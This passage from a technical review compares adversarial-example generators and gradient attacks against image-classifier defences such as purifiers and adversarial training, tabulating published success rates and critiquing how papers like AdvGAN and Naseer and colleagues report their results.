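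Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the classifier's answers, which reduces the influence of a perturbation much smaller than the noise. The scores of weak attacks again cluster, here around 26% to 27%, so the clean error is probably not far below that. GE-AdvGAN did best among the generators at 36.0%, perhaps ten points above the cluster, while LTP was only about three points above it.

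### Filters that clean the image

HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches a classifier. HGD and NRP are networks trained for this purpose, and HGD learns to restore the features the classifier would compute from the clean image. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation.

HGD worked well against simple gradient attacks and hardly at all against the best generators. I-FGSM succeeded 5.9% of the time and LTP 97.3%, about as often as on an undefended convolutional network. Errors on clean images can't explain the high success rates, because the clean error rate can't be much higher than the lowest scores in the column. A denoiser may have trouble with patterns unlike those it learned to remove, although OPS beat it too. ADA succeeded a surprisingly low 1.4% of the time, given that it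 fooled every undefended convolutional network more than 70% of the time and scored 37.0% against HGD in 2024.

The generators rank differently against the two purifiers. DSVA had the lowest success rate in the NRP column (15.3%) but the highest of the five generators against DiffPure (46.9%). LTP did well against NRP (69.8%) but had the lowest rate of the five against DiffPure (26.0%), so its high success on undefended networks is a poor guide to how well its perturbations survive purification.

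I-FGSM succeeds 42.3% of the time against the NRP purifier, more often than against any undefended network except its own surrogate, ResNet-50. NRP may have been protecting ResNet-50 or a similar network, which would explain this, but the benchmark's description of its settings doesn't name the classifier. If it was ResNet-50, the attacker would have known the classifier's weights but not the defence, which Guo and colleagues define as grey-box access.

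An attacker who knew about a filter could include it in the generator's training. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attacks adapted to the defence had defeated most methods that clean the input.

### AdvGAN against adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN in 2018 against three forms of adversarial training:

- Standard training uses FGSM examples made on the network itself.
- Ensemble training adds FGSM examples made on two other architectures.
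- Iterative training uses a stronger attack with several steps.

In these tests, the attacker had the weights of an undefended network and, as before, didn't know about the defence. The researchers made adversarial examples on that network and ran them through adversarially trained versions of the same architecture, so the examples had to transfer from one set of weights to another. The table gives the range of success rates across the three defences, beside AdvGAN's rate on the undefended network. The optimisation attack is Carlini and Wagner's slow method.

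| Architecture | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN | AdvGAN, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 1.6% to 4.4% | 3.0% to 4.6% | 5.6% to 8.0% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, Model B | 2.7% to 9.0% | 3.0% to 4.5% | 5.8% to 7.2% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, Model C | 1.6% to 2.7% | 1.9% to 3.0% | 12.6% to 18.7% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.0% to 22.8% | 10.3% to 21.4% | 14.3% to 29.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 4.7% to 14.9% | 7.6% to 13.9% | 13.9% to 20.8% | 99.3% |

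AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was Model B with iterative training, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%. The defences cut AdvGAN's success rate from more than 94% to less than 30% in every case, which makes the results a greater success for the defences than for AdvGAN, although Xiao and colleagues present them as a success for the attack.

Mistakes on unmodified images may inflate the attack success rates on CIFAR-10. All three attacks succeeded most often against iterative training, which is surprising because that defence was trained on the strongest attack. Adversarial training often makes a classifier less accurate on unmodified images, which would raise every attack's success rate. Xiao and colleagues don't report the defended classifiers' accuracy on these images. The problem matters less on MNIST, where some attacks had success rates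 below 2%, so ordinary mistakes can't have added much.

In the black-box version of the experiment, the attacks had unequal access to the target model. AdvGAN queried the undefended Model B and trained a distilled surrogate on its outputs. FGSM and the optimisation attack made no queries and used examples made on Model A. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN again used a surrogate fitted to the target ResNet, while the other two attacks used examples made on the Wide ResNet.

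| Defence | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: optimisation | MNIST: AdvGAN | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: optimisation | CIFAR-10: AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1% | 3.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Ensemble | 2.5% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| Iterative | 2.4% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 24.3% |

AdvGAN led the other two attacks by seven to ten points on MNIST but by at most about two and a half on CIFAR-10, even though it had queried the target model. A fair test would have let them use the distilled surrogate too.

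On MNIST, AdvGAN succeeded more often against the defended versions of Model B when it could only query the model (10.3% to 12.2%) than when it had Model B's weights (5.8% to 7.2%). More access should not make an attack weaker, but the surrogate distilled for the query-only attack had Model C's architecture, and examples made on Model C also did best in the tests with full access. If the attacker doesn't know about a defence, a network that produces robust perturbations may be more useful to the attacker than an exact copy of the undefended target.

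### The MNIST challenge

The abstract of AdvGAN's paper reports first place "with 92.76% accuracy" in the MNIST challenge, a public contest to attack a published network that Madry and colleagues had hardened by iterative adversarial training. The contest ranked attacks by how far they lowered the network's accuracy. The 92.76% is the network's accuracy under AdvGAN's black-box attack, not the attack's success rate, so the attack caused mistakes on at most 7.24% of the images.

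Xiao and colleagues also attacked the network with access to its weights. The table gives the best result they list for each method.

| Attack with access to the weights | Accuracy left | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.23% | 4.77% |
| PGD | 93.66% | 6.34% |
| Optimisation attack | 91.69% | 8.31% |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% | 11.07% |

AdvGAN beat the gradient attacks on a strong defence when the attacker trained the generator on the defended network itself. But its lead over the next best method was less than three percentage points, and the network still labelled almost nine images in ten correctly.

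### When a generator beat adversarial training

Naseer and colleagues achieved the strongest results for a generator against adversarial training. They trained generators against an ordinary Inception-v3 and tested them, with a perturbation budget of 16, on three networks that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. They compared the generators with TI-DIM, a momentum attack that randomly resizes the image and smooths the gradient.

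| Attack made on Inception-v3 | Defended Inception-v3, first version | Defended Inception-v3, second version | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| Generator trained on comics | 39.3% | 46.8% | 23.3% |
| Generator trained on ImageNet | 55.4% | 60.5% | 36.4% |
| The same, with blurring | 78.6% | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 69.3% | 74.6% | 64.8% |
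| The same, with blurring | 85.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |

Blurring the generator's output before clipping it to the budget added 9 to 33 points. Without blurring, the generator trained on comics did worse than TI-DIM on all three networks. The table omits the blurred version of that generator because its three published figures are identical to those for TI-DIM with a different surrogate. Two other sets of figures in the same comparison also appear twice, so the published table probably contains copying errors.

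On the defended networks, the attack by Naseer and colleagues had an average success rate of 81.7%, compared with 43.8% for TI-DIM, a gain of about 38 percentage points. They report an "absolute gain" of 86.5%, but that figure is the relative increase.

They also chose how long to train each generator based on its success against adversarially trained networks, because longer training made it worse at fooling them. The gradient attacks in the table were not tuned this way. An attacker who can't query the target would need their own adversarially trained network to choose the training length like this.

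A second test, on 5,000 ImageNet images, gave more modest results. It counted only the increase in the error rate, which excludes the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The figures are for the first defended Inception-v3.

| Attack | Budget of 16 | Budget of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal pattern from *Universal adversarial perturbations* | 1.0 points | 7.8 points |
| GAP | 5.5 points | 33.3 points |
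| Universal pattern from *Regional Homogeneity* | 32.5 points | 60.8 points |
| Generator trained on paintings | 33.9 points | 72.5 points |
| The same, with blurring | 47.8 points | 73.1 points |

At a budget of 16, the paintings generator increased this network's error by 33.9 points. Its success rate on the same network in the other test was about 35 points higher, at 69.3%, because that test used different images and a different way of counting. Without blurring, the generator was also barely better than the universal pattern from *Regional Homogeneity*.

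Even the lower figures are far above the 42.1% that the cross-domain attack scored on the adversarially trained classifier in the 2026 benchmark, where I-FGSM scored 39.7%. The defences probably explain much of the difference. Ensemble adversarial training uses only one-step FGSM examples, which look quite unlike a generator's patterns. Wang and colleagues don't describe how their classifier was trained, but it resisted nearly every attack that succeeded against the undefended networks.
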